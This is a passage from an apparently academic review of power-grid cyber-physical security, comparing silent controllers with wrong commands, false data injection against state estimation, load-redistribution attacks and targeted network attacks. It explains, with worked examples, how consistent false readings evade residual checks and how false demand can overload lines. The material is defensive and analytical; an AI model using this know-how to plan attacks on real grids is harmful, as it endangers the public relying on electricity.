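Oyewole and Jayaweera (2020), in *Power System Security With Cyber-Physical Power System Operation*, distinguish wrong commands from silence in principle. The decision-making and communication layers in their model can each be available, available with error, or unavailable. They ran random simulations of the IEEE 24-bus test grid, raising the failure rates from cyberattacks in steps from 10 to 90 percent. Attacks on the generator substations and their lines increased disconnected demand by up to 250 percent, and attacks on the transformer substations and their lines increased it by up to 117 percent.

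These figures combine errors with unavailability. After either kind of failure, the simulation selects an affected physical component and then checks the power flow, so an erroneous controller does not choose a harmful command. More attacks did not always cause more damage. On the generator side, demand losses rose until the failure rate on the lines reached 50 percent, but were lower at 70 and 90 percent. Oyewole and Jayaweera attribute this to the grid's nonlinear behaviour.

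In Liu's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Study of Robustness of Cyber-coupled Power Systems from A Complex Network Perspective*, a communication node can become infected and attack a power node during the cascade, rather than simply being deleted. Liu compares attack and defence strategies and finds that defenders usually do best by copying the attacker's strategy. The model shows that a network cascade can include nodes that keep acting after they fail, but the thesis mainly compares strategies with each other rather than infection with silence.

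### Frequency control: a false reading can replace a real fault

Frequency control is simple enough to compare the two failures by hand. Each control area computes its area control error (ACE), which combines two deviations from plan: how much power it exchanges with its neighbours, and the frequency. With exports counted as positive,

$$\text{ACE} = \Delta P_{\text{exchange}} + \beta\,\Delta f,$$

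where $\beta$ is the area's response to frequency in megawatts per hertz. The central controller adjusts the area's plants until the ACE is zero.

If someone falsifies the frequency reading, the controller receives $\text{ACE} + e$ and drives that sum to zero, which leaves the true ACE at $-e$. *Vulnerability Assessment of Load Frequency Control Considering Cyber Security* (2020) shows analytically that the frequency settles off target by $e$ divided by the sum of $\beta$ over all areas, and that the flows between areas stay wrong too.

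Suppose an area has a $\beta$ of 5,000 megawatts per hertz in a grid with a total of 20,000. A false reading makes the frequency look 0.04 hertz too high, so $e$ is 200 megawatts. The controller turns down the area's plants, which leaves the frequency only 0.01 hertz too low but makes the area import 150 megawatts more than planned. Such a small change in frequency might attract little attention, but the extra load on the lines could be serious.

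Suppose instead that the readings are correct but central control is silent, and the area loses a 200-megawatt plant. Governors across the grid make up the loss in proportion to $\beta$. The frequency again falls by 0.01 hertz, the area's own plants add 50 megawatts, and its imports rise by 150 megawatts. If $\beta$ matches the plants' real response, the final state is the same as with the false reading. A false reading can therefore have the same effect as a plant failure and a silent controller together, even when nothing is broken.

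Separate simulation studies support each half of this comparison. *Cyber-Physical Co-Simulation of Load Frequency Control under Load-Altering Attacks* (2025) includes a case in which attackers change the demand while only the generators' local control is active. The grid stays stable, but the frequency doesn't return to normal. *A Taxonomy of Data Attacks in Power Systems* (2020) describes attacks in which false measurements show too much generation in one area. The controller reduces output, the frequency falls, and customers lose power.

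*Defense against DoS and load altering attacks via model-free control* (2021) includes a blocked generator control and a sudden change in demand in one model. Because the change in demand is a disturbance from outside the control system, the model doesn't compare silence with misoperation. The change resembles the line fault in the three-line example more than the wrong command.

### What happened in simulated chemical plants

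The most direct comparison of the two failures comes from chemical engineering. In *Understanding the physical and economic consequences of attacks on control systems*, Huang, Cárdenas and colleagues (2009) simulated a reactor for 40 hours, with each attack lasting from hour 10 to hour 30. The reactor's controllers use three sensors to adjust three valves, and the pressure must stay below 3,000 kilopascals. When the researchers blocked a signal, the receiving device kept using the last value it had received. When they falsified one, they tried several kinds of error, and extreme values did the most damage.

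Blocking any single signal had no major effect once the reactor was in a steady state. The false signals had very different results:

| Change to one signal | Result |
|---|---|
| Sensor for one ingredient reads its maximum | Pressure stays safe |
| Pressure sensor reads zero | Pressure passes the limit after about 20 hours |
| Outlet valve receives an order to close | Pressure rises from 2,700 to 2,900 kilopascals but stays safe |
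| Main feed valve receives an order to open fully | Pressure passes the limit, faster than in any other single-signal attack |

When the outlet valve is wrongly closed, a second control loop detects the rising pressure and reduces the feed, so the error is less dangerous than it looks. $c$ matters in the severity ratio because a wrong command often has to overcome other controllers that are still working correctly. Most single errors in this plant did not overcome them.

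Huang and colleagues then combined two failures that were harmless on their own. They blocked the pressure sensor and halved the reading of the production rate. The controller opened the feed valve to make up for the apparent shortfall. The pressure rose, but its reading stayed the same, so the loop that controls pressure did nothing, and the reactor passed the limit fairly quickly. Silence was dangerous here because it removed the correction that would have contained a mild error. Adding up the effects of each failure alone would have predicted almost no damage.

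Krotofil and Cárdenas (2013), in *Resilience of Process Control Systems to Cyber-Physical Attacks*, used a full model of a larger plant, with random changes in the composition of its feed. They falsified 16 sensors one at a time, first with a low value and then with a high one. The values came from the range each sensor shows during the largest disturbance the plant can handle, so all were plausible. Of the 32 false readings, 24 forced the plant to shut down, after about 20 minutes to 8 hours. The other eight only raised costs or made production less steady.

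How long the false signal lasted also mattered. A false low pressure reading took 8 hours to cause a shutdown. When Krotofil and Cárdenas applied it for only 2 hours at a time, with 8-hour breaks, the controller brought the pressure back to normal within 3 hours each time.

In these 24 cases, the plant's safety limits shut it down before anything exploded, and the damage was lost production. The study still shows that results from the small reactor may understate the harm from false readings, and they may understate the harm from silence too. Krotofil and Cárdenas define a blocked sensor as the earlier study does, but their plant never settles into a perfectly steady state, so a frozen reading gradually becomes wrong. They also cite simulations by other researchers in which blocking a few sensors and valves at once had effects ranging from negligible to drastic.

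### Control centres that are "not operational" or "incorrect"

Researchers who design control centres usually rank misoperation as worse than silence from the start. A control centre collects measurements and sends commands through a *SCADA* (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. *Highly Available Smart Grid Control Centers through Intrusion Tolerance* (2012) already models an undetected intrusion separately from a complete failure of the control centre.

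Bommareddy, Gilby and colleagues, in *Data-Centric Analysis of Compound Threats to Critical Infrastructure Control Systems* (2022), applied a similar distinction to Oahu, Hawaii. They simulated 1,000 versions of a Category 2 hurricane and recorded which control sites flooded. They then added either an intruder who takes over one server or an attack that cuts one site off from the network. In each case the attacker can see what the storm has done and picks the most damaging target.

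| Design | Hurricane only | Hurricane and one server taken over | Hurricane and one site cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| One centre, two servers | 90.5% working, 9.5% silent | 90.5% can act wrongly, 9.5% silent | 100% silent |
| One centre, six servers that check each other | 90.5% working, 9.5% silent | 90.5% working, 9.5% silent | 100% silent |
| Two centres, two servers each | 90.5% working, 9.5% silent | 90.5% can act wrongly, 9.5% silent | 90.5% working after a delay, 9.5% silent |

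Six servers at one site can outvote an intruder, but they all go silent if the site loses its connection. A second site can take over when that happens, though a backup alone doesn't protect against an intruder. A design with six servers at each of three sites stayed in operation in 90.5 percent of the simulated hurricanes, whether the attack was an intrusion, a lost connection or both. No design could keep operating in the other 9.5 percent, because every storm that flooded the main control centre in Honolulu also flooded the planned backup at Waiau. When Bommareddy and colleagues moved the backup to Kahe, which stayed dry in those storms, the two-centre design could recover from every simulated hurricane that came without an attack.

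In *Tolerating Compound Threats in Critical Infrastructure Control Systems*, Bommareddy, Khan and colleagues (2024) state that an attacker prefers a system that acts incorrectly to one that is down, and one that is down to one that is merely delayed. An attacker who already controls enough servers to make the system act incorrectly will therefore not cut off the site, since this would only weaken their own control.

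This ranking is an assumption about what attackers want. The model contains no power lines or customers, so it can't show how much demand would go unmet under each outcome. The three-line example supports the ranking, as long as the attacker knows which commands do harm. But it also suggests that the gap between the two outcomes is smallest during a hurricane, when lines are failing and a silent control centre can't respond.

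## Can false measurements make a working control centre overload its own lines?

If false measurements are consistent with each other, a working control centre may send out a plan that would be safe for the grid they describe but overloads lines in the real one. Simulated results range from a chain of line outages to no overload, mostly because the simulations assume different amounts of spare line capacity.

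### From measurements to commands

*N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an energy management system that repeats three calculations.

1. State estimation infers the condition of the grid from its measurements, including how much power each place is using.
2. Contingency analysis simulates the loss of each line in turn and lists the lines that would then exceed their limits or come close.
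3. Economic dispatch finds the cheapest generator settings that meet demand and keep the listed lines within their limits, both now and after any of the simulated losses.

The plants receive the new settings, the flows change, and the cycle starts again with fresh measurements. Load forecasting and voltage and stability analysis also use the state estimate, according to *A Taxonomy of Data Attacks in Power Systems*. An error in the first step therefore affects almost everything the control centre does afterwards.

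### Why consistent false data pass the error check

A grid has more meters than it strictly needs, so engineers can check the readings against each other. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, use the standard linear model for this:

$$z = Hx + e.$$

Here $z$ is the list of readings and $e$ the meter errors. The unknown state $x$ consists of the voltage angle at each bus, and these angles together determine the flow on every line. The matrix $H$ follows from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. The best estimate of the state is

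$$\hat{x} = (H^TWH)^{-1}H^TWz,$$

where $W$ gives more weight to accurate meters. The residual $r = z - H\hat{x}$ is the difference between the actual readings and the readings that the estimated state implies. If its length $\|r\|$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the program reports bad data. Engineers choose $\tau$ so that ordinary meter noise rarely sets off the alarm.

Suppose three equally accurate meters measure the same flow of 80 megawatts into a town. The flow is the only unknown, so $H$ is a column of three ones and the estimate is the average of the three readings.

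| Readings, MW | Estimate, MW | Residuals | $\lVert r\rVert$ | Alarm if $\tau = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79, 81, 80 | 80 | −1, 1, 0 | 1.4 | No |
| 79, 81, 50 | 70 | 9, 11, −20 | 24.5 | Yes |
| 49, 51, 50 | 50 | −1, 1, 0 | 1.4 | No |

A single false reading disagrees with the other two and triggers the alarm. If all three readings drop by 30 megawatts, they agree as closely as before and do not trigger the alarm, but the estimate is wrong by 30 megawatts. The control centre would receive the same readings if the town were really using 50 megawatts.

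Liu and colleagues proved that this holds for any grid that fits the linear model. Suppose the false data add $Hc$ to the readings, where $c$ is any change in the state. The estimate then moves from $\hat{x}$ to $\hat{x}+c$, and the new residual is

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x}+c) = z - H\hat{x}.$$

False data injection replaces meter readings with false ones that leave the same residual as the true readings, so the false readings pass the error check whenever the true ones would have. Lowering the check's threshold doesn't help, because it would reject both equally often. On a test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, false readings from 10 meters were usually enough to change one state variable by a chosen amount.

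Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) add some limits in the journal version, published under the same title. An attacker has to know the current $H$, which changes with maintenance and outages, and experienced operators may notice the attack. The linear model also becomes inaccurate for large grids. In the full nonlinear model, consistent false readings depend on the grid's present state as well as its layout. The review *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) notes that an attacker would find it difficult to obtain the same state estimate as the operators.

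### How a line that looks underused becomes overloaded

A wrong estimate does harm only if it leads to a harmful command. Yuan, Li and Ren (2011), in *Modeling Load Redistribution Attacks in Power Systems*, studied false data that make demand appear to have moved between places while the total stays the same. They modelled this load redistribution attack as a two-level problem. At the upper level, an attacker picks the false demand that does the most damage, and at the lower level, the operator responds with the cheapest dispatch that looks safe. The attacker has to predict this response because the dispatch causes the damage.

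In the original model damage means a higher operating cost. Later versions maximise the true flow on one target line $\ell$ instead:

$$\max_{\Delta D}\; f_\ell(P^*, D) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i \Delta D_i = 0, \quad |\Delta D_i| \le \alpha D_i.$$

$D$ is the true demand, $\Delta D$ the false change, and $\alpha$ the largest change, as a share of demand at a bus, that operators would find believable. The generator settings $P^*$ come from the lower level:

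$$P^* = \arg\min_P\; \text{cost}(P) \quad\text{with}\quad |f_k(P, D+\Delta D)| \le f_k^{\max} \text{ for every line } k,$$

and with total output equal to total demand. The operator applies the limits to flows calculated from the false demand $D+\Delta D$, but the real flows depend on $D$.

Suppose a grid has two regions, West and East, joined by one line that can carry 100 megawatts. The West has a cheap plant that can produce up to 220 megawatts, and the East has an expensive one that can produce up to 100. True demand is 100 megawatts in the West and 200 in the East.

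| Megawatts | True data | 20 MW of demand seem to move west | 20 MW of demand seem to move east |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent demand, West and East | 100 and 200 | 120 and 180 | 80 and 220 |
| Output of the western plant | 200 | 220 | 180 |
| Output of the eastern plant | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Apparent flow on the line | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True flow on the line | 100 | 120 | 80 |
| Demand disconnected | 0 | 0 at first | 20 |

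When false readings make 20 megawatts of demand seem to move west, the line at first appears to carry only 80 megawatts. Western power is cheaper, so the dispatch raises the western plant's output by 20 megawatts and lowers the eastern plant's by 20. The control centre calculates that the line now carries 220 minus 120, or 100 megawatts, which is its limit. But the West still uses only 100 megawatts, so the line actually carries 120. As long as the false readings continue, the line appears to operators to be at its limit, and they have no reason to reduce the flow.

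In the last column, the line appears to carry 120, so the operators turn down the western plant to relieve an overload that doesn't exist. The eastern plant is already at its maximum, so they also have to disconnect 20 megawatts of customers. Yuan, Li and Ren (2012), in *Quantitative Analysis of Load Redistribution Attacks in Power Systems*, distinguish immediate from delayed damage. Disconnecting customers is immediate damage, while a hidden overload causes delayed damage when the line trips.

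The overload occurs only if the line's limit was already restricting the dispatch. If the line could carry 150 megawatts, the western plant would already run at its maximum of 220 and the line would carry 120. False data could make that flow look like 100 megawatts, but the plant would have no more power to send.

### From one overload to a chain of outages

Che, Liu and colleagues extended the idea from one line to several in *False Data Injection Attacks Induced Sequential Outages in Power Systems* (2019). Their method identifies critical lines, then chooses false data that make a particular sequence of them trip, which leads to further failures. From simulations on the IEEE 118-bus grid, they concluded that such an attack could do substantial damage and had a high chance of occurring. A related brief, *Revealing Impacts of Cyber Attacks on Power Grids Vulnerability to Cascading Failures*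 (2019), looks for the starting outages that false data make most likely, then simulates the cascade from each. It also reports an increased risk on a 118-bus grid.

In these studies, false measurements lead to a cascade without any initial equipment failure, which is the strongest case for treating false data as worse than silence. However, Chu and colleagues list the sequential-outage study among those that model the operator's response with a simplified dispatch. This dispatch keeps flows within the limits that apply while every line is in service, but ignores what would happen after the next outage. It therefore loads lines right up to their limits, as in the two-region example, so even a small error is enough to overload them.

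### The test on a 2,000-bus Texas grid

Chu and colleagues tested attacks on a simulated control centre that also runs contingency analysis and keeps reserves. They used a synthetic grid on the footprint of Texas, with 2,000 buses, 3,210 lines and transformers, and 432 generators. Their first attacker knew the network, the demand and the generators' costs, but planned against the simplified dispatch.

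At peak demand, the most heavily loaded piece of equipment was a transformer at about 77 percent of its limit. The attacker predicted an overload there for every size of false demand change, but the true flow didn't change. The simplified dispatch would have run the transformer at its limit, so making it look underused would have caused more power to be sent through it. In the full dispatch, the transformer's limit wasn't restricting anything, so making it look even less loaded had no effect. The results were similar for the five most heavily loaded branches (lines or transformers).

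The researchers then gave the attacker full knowledge of the control centre's calculations, including its reserve rules and the speed at which each plant can change its output. Before the attack, contingency analysis flagged 25 cases in which a branch would exceed 90 percent of its emergency limit if another particular branch failed. The attacker could cause an overload in 8 of the 25 by falsifying demand by at most 10 percent at any bus. In seven of these, the flow exceeded the emergency limit by less than 8 percent, and in the eighth by about 11 percent. Since the emergency limits were set 15 percent above the normal ones, the worst overload was about 28 percent above normal.

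All eight overloads required the other branch to fail first. With everything in service, the attacker couldn't overload any of the five most heavily loaded branches, even with false changes of up to 90 percent of demand. The attacks also had to be very large. One changed the apparent state of 250 load buses, which required controlling measurements across more than 800 buses. Such an attack is much harder than changing one state variable with 10 meters, because a megawatt of false demand usually changes the flow on a distant line by only a fraction of a megawatt.

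Chu and colleagues argue that an attacker who can physically cause the required outage could trip several lines without needing false data. They add that an overloaded line takes time to heat up, so operators may restore the failed line before the overloaded one trips. The first argument doesn't apply to an attacker who waits for an ordinary fault. A line that fails once a year on average has about an 8 percent chance of failing in any given month. But the attacker would have to keep the false data consistent across much of the grid for that month, while demand and the network keep changing.

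### Spare capacity decides the result

An earlier study involving two of the same researchers isolates the effect of spare capacity. In *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack* (2015), Liang, Sankar and Kosut let an attacker falsify every measurement on a 24-bus grid with the simplified dispatch. None of the 38 attack scenarios caused an overload with the original line limits, but some did after the researchers halved every limit. In one test with a full nonlinear model, the attack overloaded its target and three other branches.

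| Study | Test grid | Limits in the simulated dispatch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | 118 buses | Lines in service only | Lines trip in a chosen sequence |
| Liang and colleagues | 24 buses | Lines in service only, original values | No overload |
| Liang and colleagues | 24 buses | Lines in service only, values halved | Overloads |
| Chu and colleagues | 2,000 buses | Lines in service and after a single loss | Overloads only after a separate outage |

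The 24-bus grid was safe at its original limits even without contingency constraints because it had plenty of spare capacity. Contingency constraints matter most in grids with less to spare, because they force operators to keep some capacity free. The studies are therefore consistent. False data can directly overload a line that the dispatch has already loaded to its limit, but usually can't when the dispatch must keep capacity free for the next outage.

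In the two-region example, N-1 security would require a second line, so suppose there are two parallel lines of 100 megawatts each. The dispatch still limits the total flow to 100 so that either line could carry all of it, and each normally carries 50. The same false data raise the true total to 120, or 60 per line, which is harmless unless one line fails and the other has to carry all 120. To overload both lines without an outage, the false data would have to hide more than 100 megawatts, half of the East's demand.

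A silent control centre does even less harm here. The lines stay at 50 megawatts each, and after one failure the other carries 100, which is within its limit. Nobody loses power unless both fail, as long as demand stays constant. Suppose each line fails with probability $q$ during a ten-hour period, independently of the other. Under false data, one failure is enough to cut off 120 megawatts, assuming nobody corrects the overload in time. Under silence, it takes two failures to cut off 100. The severity ratio is then

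$$R = \frac{120\,[1-(1-q)^2]}{100\,q^2} = \frac{1.2\,(2-q)}{q}.$$

With one failure per line per year, $q$ is about 0.00114 and the ratio is about 2,100. In a storm with $q = 0.5$, the ratio is 3.6. The false data do damage in only about 0.2 percent of ordinary ten-hour periods, which supports Chu and colleagues' conclusion that harm is unlikely. But N-1 security makes harm from silence even less likely, so false data can still be far worse in relative terms.

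This protection can also be missing while operators are restoring N-1 security after a first outage. A line may already be at its emergency limit then, and the hidden overload that Chu and colleagues found would be a real one. The sequential-outage model probably fits this situation better than it fits normal operation.

### How much false demand would operators believe?

The other important assumption is the size of $\alpha$. On the 24-bus grid with its original limits, Liang and colleagues found no attack that changed the flow on a target line by more than 1 percent when false changes in demand were capped at 20 percent. With a cap of 30 percent, they found 12 such attacks. An operator who compares apparent demand with the forecast may therefore prevent much of the harm, even though the residual test detects nothing.

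In *An Enhanced Energy Management System Including a Real-Time Load-Redistribution Threat Analysis Tool*, Kaviani and Hedman (2020) turned this into a more specific check. To overload a given line, false demand has to rise at some buses and fall at others, in a pattern that depends on how strongly each bus affects the line. Forecast errors rarely follow the same pattern. Their program counts how many of the most influential buses deviate in the harmful direction and raises an alarm if the count passes that line's threshold. It then estimates the true demand and constrains the dispatch to limit the true flows. They developed and tested the method on the 2,383-bus Polish grid.

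The check only needs to find which lines are at risk, so that the control centre can keep power off them. It doesn't need to identify the false meters, which may be impossible during an attack. Keeping power off those lines raises the cost of dispatch, but a false alarm does little damage.

### Solar data, false alarms and forecast errors

Most of these models assume that nobody can falsify measurements of generator output, because control centres communicate directly with large power plants. Verma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Solar Integration on Grid Security*, point out that small solar plants often have no such link. They modelled 35 of the 54 generators on the 118-bus grid as solar and let an attacker falsify measurements of both demand and solar output by up to 50 percent.

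The false data made selected lines appear to carry at least 130 percent of their limits, and the dispatch disconnected customers to relieve them. At night, with false demand data alone, it disconnected 76 megawatts. At the solar peak, with false demand and solar data together, it disconnected 126 megawatts, or 3 percent of the grid's 4,242 megawatts of demand. False solar data alone led to the loss of 34 megawatts.

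This is the immediate damage from the last column of the two-region example, and it needs neither a hidden overload nor a separate outage. N-1 security may not help much against it, because contingency constraints add more limits to the dispatch and false data can make each of them appear violated. A full dispatch would probably rearrange generation before it disconnected anyone, but the model of Verma and colleagues has no contingency constraints, so it can't show how often that would be enough. Operators would also be more likely to notice false changes of 50 percent than the 10 percent changes in most of the Texas results.

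Other recent simulations add less evidence than their results suggest. *Analyzing the Impact of AC False Data Injection Attacks* (Iranpour and Narimani, 2025) used a nonlinear model of a 39-bus grid but entered the false state directly into the simulator. The line flows it reports are therefore those that operators would believe in, not those that result from their commands. False data designed to change the state as little as possible raised the apparent flow on one line by 30 percent. A less careful version more than quadrupled it but left much larger residuals, so an attacker who wants a larger effect has to accept a higher risk of detection.

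Tossa, Madrigal and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Stepped Cyber-Physical Simulation of DoS, DoD, and FDI Attacks*, compared withheld and false data on a 14-bus grid over a simulated day. They report that false demand data caused the largest physical disturbance, with line losses averaging 16.9 megawatts, against 9.3 when the demand data were frozen. But their program uses both the false and the frozen demand as real demand, so the comparison is between two changes in consumption, at different times of day. It provides little evidence of how a control centre would respond to either kind of data.

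*Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure* (2026) reports that attacks on electricity demand can exceed the N-1 margin in a near-realistic model of the German grid. These attacks change the real flows directly, so they don't depend on deceiving the control centre.

The margins that operators keep for ordinary uncertainty may also offer some protection against false measurements. In *Conformal Margins for Electrical Transmission Capacity Under Fixed Balancing Policies* (2026), ordinary forecast errors alone overloaded lines by up to about 15 percent. When the dispatch left a margin on each line based on past errors, all lines stayed within their limits in 131 of 132 test cases, and the one overload was below 0.3 percent. The same margin would absorb a false shift in demand similar in size to those errors. An attacker who knows the margin can aim for a larger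 shift, but it would stand out more from the forecast.

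## Are coordinated wrong commands the same as a targeted attack on a network?

False measurements do harm only through the control centre's response, but someone who commands equipment directly in several places at once doesn't depend on that response. In network theory, a targeted attack is one in which the attacker chooses which nodes to delete. This model is exact for coordinated wrong commands when the controllers can only disconnect equipment. Many controllers can also raise flows, reconnect lines or change settings, so the damage from the worst set of deletions is only a lower bound on the worst damage their commands could do.

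### Random and targeted removal in one network

The harm from a targeted attack depends on how unequally links are distributed among nodes. A node's degree $d$ is its number of links. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, most degrees are close to the average, $k$. In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with degree $d$ falls as $d^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ usually between 2 and 3, so most nodes have few links and a few hubs have very many.

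Callaway, Newman and colleagues, in *Network robustness and fragility*, derived a condition that covers both kinds of network. Let $P(d)$ be the share of nodes with degree $d$, and $s_d$ the share of those nodes that survive the attack. A giant component remains as long as

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_d d(d-1)\,P(d)\,s_d > 1.$$

A randomly chosen link leads to a node of degree $d$ with probability $dP(d)/k$. That node has survived with probability $s_d$ and has $d-1$ other links. The left side is therefore the average number of links that lead onward, and the connected part keeps growing if this average is above one.

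Under random removal, $s_d$ is the same for every degree. For an Erdős–Rényi graph with $k=4$, the condition then gives the same limit of 75 percent as before. If the attacker removes the highest-degree nodes first, the limit drops to about 36 percent.

The gap is much wider in scale-free networks. If $\gamma$ is below 3, the hubs make the sum grow without limit as the network gets larger. *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* showed that random removal then never breaks up the network. In *Stability and topology of scale-free networks under attack and defense strategies*, Gallos, Cohen and colleagues asked how much an attacker has to know. With $\gamma = 2.5$, an attacker who has a 20 percent chance of identifying the best-connected 1 percent of nodes needs to remove about 25 percent of the network to break it up, while one who knows all the hubs needs to remove only about 7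 percent. So fairly poor information accounts for most of the drop from the 100 percent required by random removal.

Real networks are slightly less extreme because they have a largest hub. Callaway and colleagues calculated that a network with $\gamma = 2.5$ and a cutoff at around 100 links can lose more than 80 percent of its nodes at random and keep its giant component. In another of their networks, with $\gamma = 2.7$, removing the best-connected 1 percent of nodes was enough to destroy the giant component. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* put the critical share of best-connected nodes at about 3 percent for a map of the Internet.

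### Targeted attacks on linked networks

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2010), in *Robustness of interdependent networks under targeted attack*, extended this to two networks that depend on each other. The attacker's choice affects only the first step of the cascade, and after that the damage spreads by the same rules as after a random failure. They could therefore turn the targeted problem into a random one:

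1. Give each node in network A a chance of removal proportional to $d^\alpha$. With $\alpha=0$ the removal is random, with a large $\alpha$ the hubs go first, and with a negative $\alpha$ the hubs are protected.
2. Calculate the degrees of the remaining nodes after cutting their links to the removed ones.
3. Find a network A′ that would have the same degrees after a random removal of the same size.
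4. Run the usual cascade between A′ and network B.

If A is an Erdős–Rényi graph and $\alpha=1$, then A′ is another Erdős–Rényi graph with a lower average degree,

$$k' = k\left(1+\frac{\ln p}{k}\right)^2,$$

where $p$ is the share of nodes that survive the initial attack. With $k=4$ and $p=0.7$, $k'$ is about 3.3. Deleting 30 percent of the nodes with a preference for well-connected ones thus does the same damage as deleting a random 30 percent from a network with 3.3 links per node.

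The table gives the share of nodes an attacker must delete from one network to destroy the giant component, calculated for Erdős–Rényi graphs with $k=4$.

| Choice of nodes | Single network | Two linked networks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 75 percent | 39 percent |
| Chance proportional to degree | 59 percent | 32 percent |
| Highest degree first | 36 percent | 21 percent |

Linking the networks and targeting the hubs each cut the threshold roughly in half, and doing both cut it to less than a third. *The influence of the broadness of the degree distribution on network's robustness* (2015) used the same mapping for localized attacks, which remove a node and then the nodes around it.

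Protecting the hubs helps less in linked networks than in a single network. Huang and colleagues considered scale-free networks with an average degree of 4 and an exponent of 2.8, in which only the least-connected nodes fail at first. A single network never collapses, but a linked pair does once about 54 percent of the nodes in one network have failed. A node with few links in one network may be paired with a hub in the other, so protecting the first network's hubs leaves some of the second's exposed.

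Zhou and Bashan (2019), in *Dependency-based targeted attacks in interdependent networks*, studied a version of the model where only some nodes have a partner in the other network. They found that deleting these dependent nodes first often does less harm than random deletion, even though each such deletion takes out two nodes. Suppose 60 percent of nodes have a partner and $k=4$. If the attacker deletes 70 percent of network A, starting with the dependent nodes, none of the remaining nodes depends on network B. The cascade stops, and about 9 percent of A's nodes stay connected to one another. A random deletion of the same size leaves some dependent nodes in place, and the cascade destroys the rest of the network. When almost all nodes were dependent, deleting the dependent nodes first did more harm than random deletion.

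### If controllers can only disconnect things

Suppose each of $m$ controllers can do harm only by disconnecting the component it controls. Choosing a set of wrong commands is then the same as choosing a set of components to remove, so the worst $m$ commands are the worst $m$ removals under any damage model. The argument also holds if a controller operates all the breakers in a substation, although its command then removes several lines at once.

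Silent controllers cause the same removals if their devices disconnect when they stop receiving commands. An attacker who can choose which controllers to silence can then do the same damage as one who sends wrong commands through them. If the devices instead hold their last setting, silencing the controllers removes nothing from the network, and only wrong commands have the effect of a targeted attack.

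### How rare are dangerous combinations?

Percolation thresholds measure connectivity, so they don't show which removals would overload a grid. In *A “Random Chemistry” Algorithm for Identifying Multiple Contingencies that Initiate Cascading Failure*, Eppstein and Hines (2012) looked for such removals among the 2,896 branches of the Polish test grid. They first adjusted the model so that no single outage could start a large cascade, defined as one that separates at least 10 percent of the buses from the main grid.

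The search algorithm starts with 80 random outages, which usually cause a large cascade. It tests random subsets of half that size until it finds one that still causes a large cascade, then shrinks that subset in the same way. Once five outages are left, it removes them one at a time until every remaining outage is necessary for the cascade. Finding a dangerous pair of outages took about 150 simulations on average, compared with about 12,500 for random guessing.

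| Simultaneous outages | Possible sets | Dangerous sets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.19 million | 336 | 1 in 12,476 |
| 3 | 4.04 billion | about 26,900 (estimated) | 1 in 150,000 |

The second row counts only triples in which all three outages are necessary, so it doesn't show that three outages are safer than two. A triple that contains a dangerous pair is usually dangerous too. Each of the 336 dangerous pairs can be combined with 2,894 possible third outages, which adds almost a million triples and raises the share of dangerous triples to roughly 1 in 4,000.

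Only 192 branches appeared in any dangerous pair, and one branch appeared in a third of those pairs. Lightly loaded branches also mattered. If Eppstein and Hines had ignored every branch that carried less than 50 megawatts, they would have missed 12 percent of the dangerous pairs and 49 percent of the dangerous triples.

Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein (2014), in *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry*, prepared the same grid differently and counted blackouts of at least 5 percent of demand. They found 540 dangerous pairs and confirmed the number by simulating every pair. Halving the outage probabilities of three branches reduced total cascade risk by 33 percent. *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages* (2019) notes that in large grids it is infeasible to search exhaustively through combinations larger than pairs.

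Coordination greatly changes the severity ratio, in which $c$ is the share of wrong commands that do harm. For a malfunction that opens two random branches of this grid, $c$ is about 0.008 percent. With the other numbers from the earlier three-line example, the ratio on a quiet day falls from 1,170 to about 0.09, and silence becomes the worse failure. For an attacker who knows one of the 336 pairs, the ratio returns to 1,170. Because the calculation combines numbers from two very different grids, it is a better guide to how much that knowledge matters than to the ratio itself.

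Coordination also removes the protection that comes from independent failures. Rezaei and colleagues assume that each branch fails about once a year for an hour. If failures are independent, a given pair of branches is out together for an average of one hour every 8,760 years. A coordinated command can open both branches at any moment.

Both searches use a simplified power flow calculation that leaves out voltage collapse and faulty relays, so they probably miss some dangerous pairs. They also assume all the outages happen at the same time.

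Grid designers can make it less useful for an attacker to know which lines matter. Ozel, Sinopoli and Yagan (2018), in *Optimizing Robustness against Cascading Failures under Max-Load Targeted Attack*, studied an attacker who removes the most heavily loaded lines, with the lost load spread equally over the survivors. If loads range evenly from 0 to 1 and every line has spare capacity $S$, the network collapses when the removed share $r$ satisfies

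$$\frac{2r-r^2}{2(1-r)} = S.$$

With $S=0.5$, this happens at 38 percent, compared with 50 percent for random removal. Ozel and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the best defence is to divide a fixed total of spare capacity equally among the lines. Power in a real grid doesn't spread equally, but the result also held in simulations where part of the load went to neighbouring lines.

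### Removing a line can help, and adding one can hurt

Disconnecting a line in a power grid can relieve an overload, whereas deleting another node in a percolation model never makes the surviving component larger. Suppose a plant at A sends 90 megawatts to a city at C, partly over a direct line and partly through a substation at B, and the three lines AB, BC and AC are electrically identical. The route through B has twice the resistance to flow, so it carries 30 megawatts and the direct line carries 60. If BC can carry only 25, it is overloaded. Disconnecting AB sends all 90 megawatts over the direct line, which is harmless if that line can carry 100.

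In the same example, if AB is already open and a controller wrongly reconnects it, BC becomes overloaded. This command adds a line, so no set of removals can represent it, and a percolation model would treat it as an improvement.

Rezaei and colleagues found indirect evidence of this in the Polish grid. They added every possible third outage to each of the 540 dangerous pairs. Some of the resulting blackouts were smaller than those the pairs caused alone, but usually by less than 2 percent.

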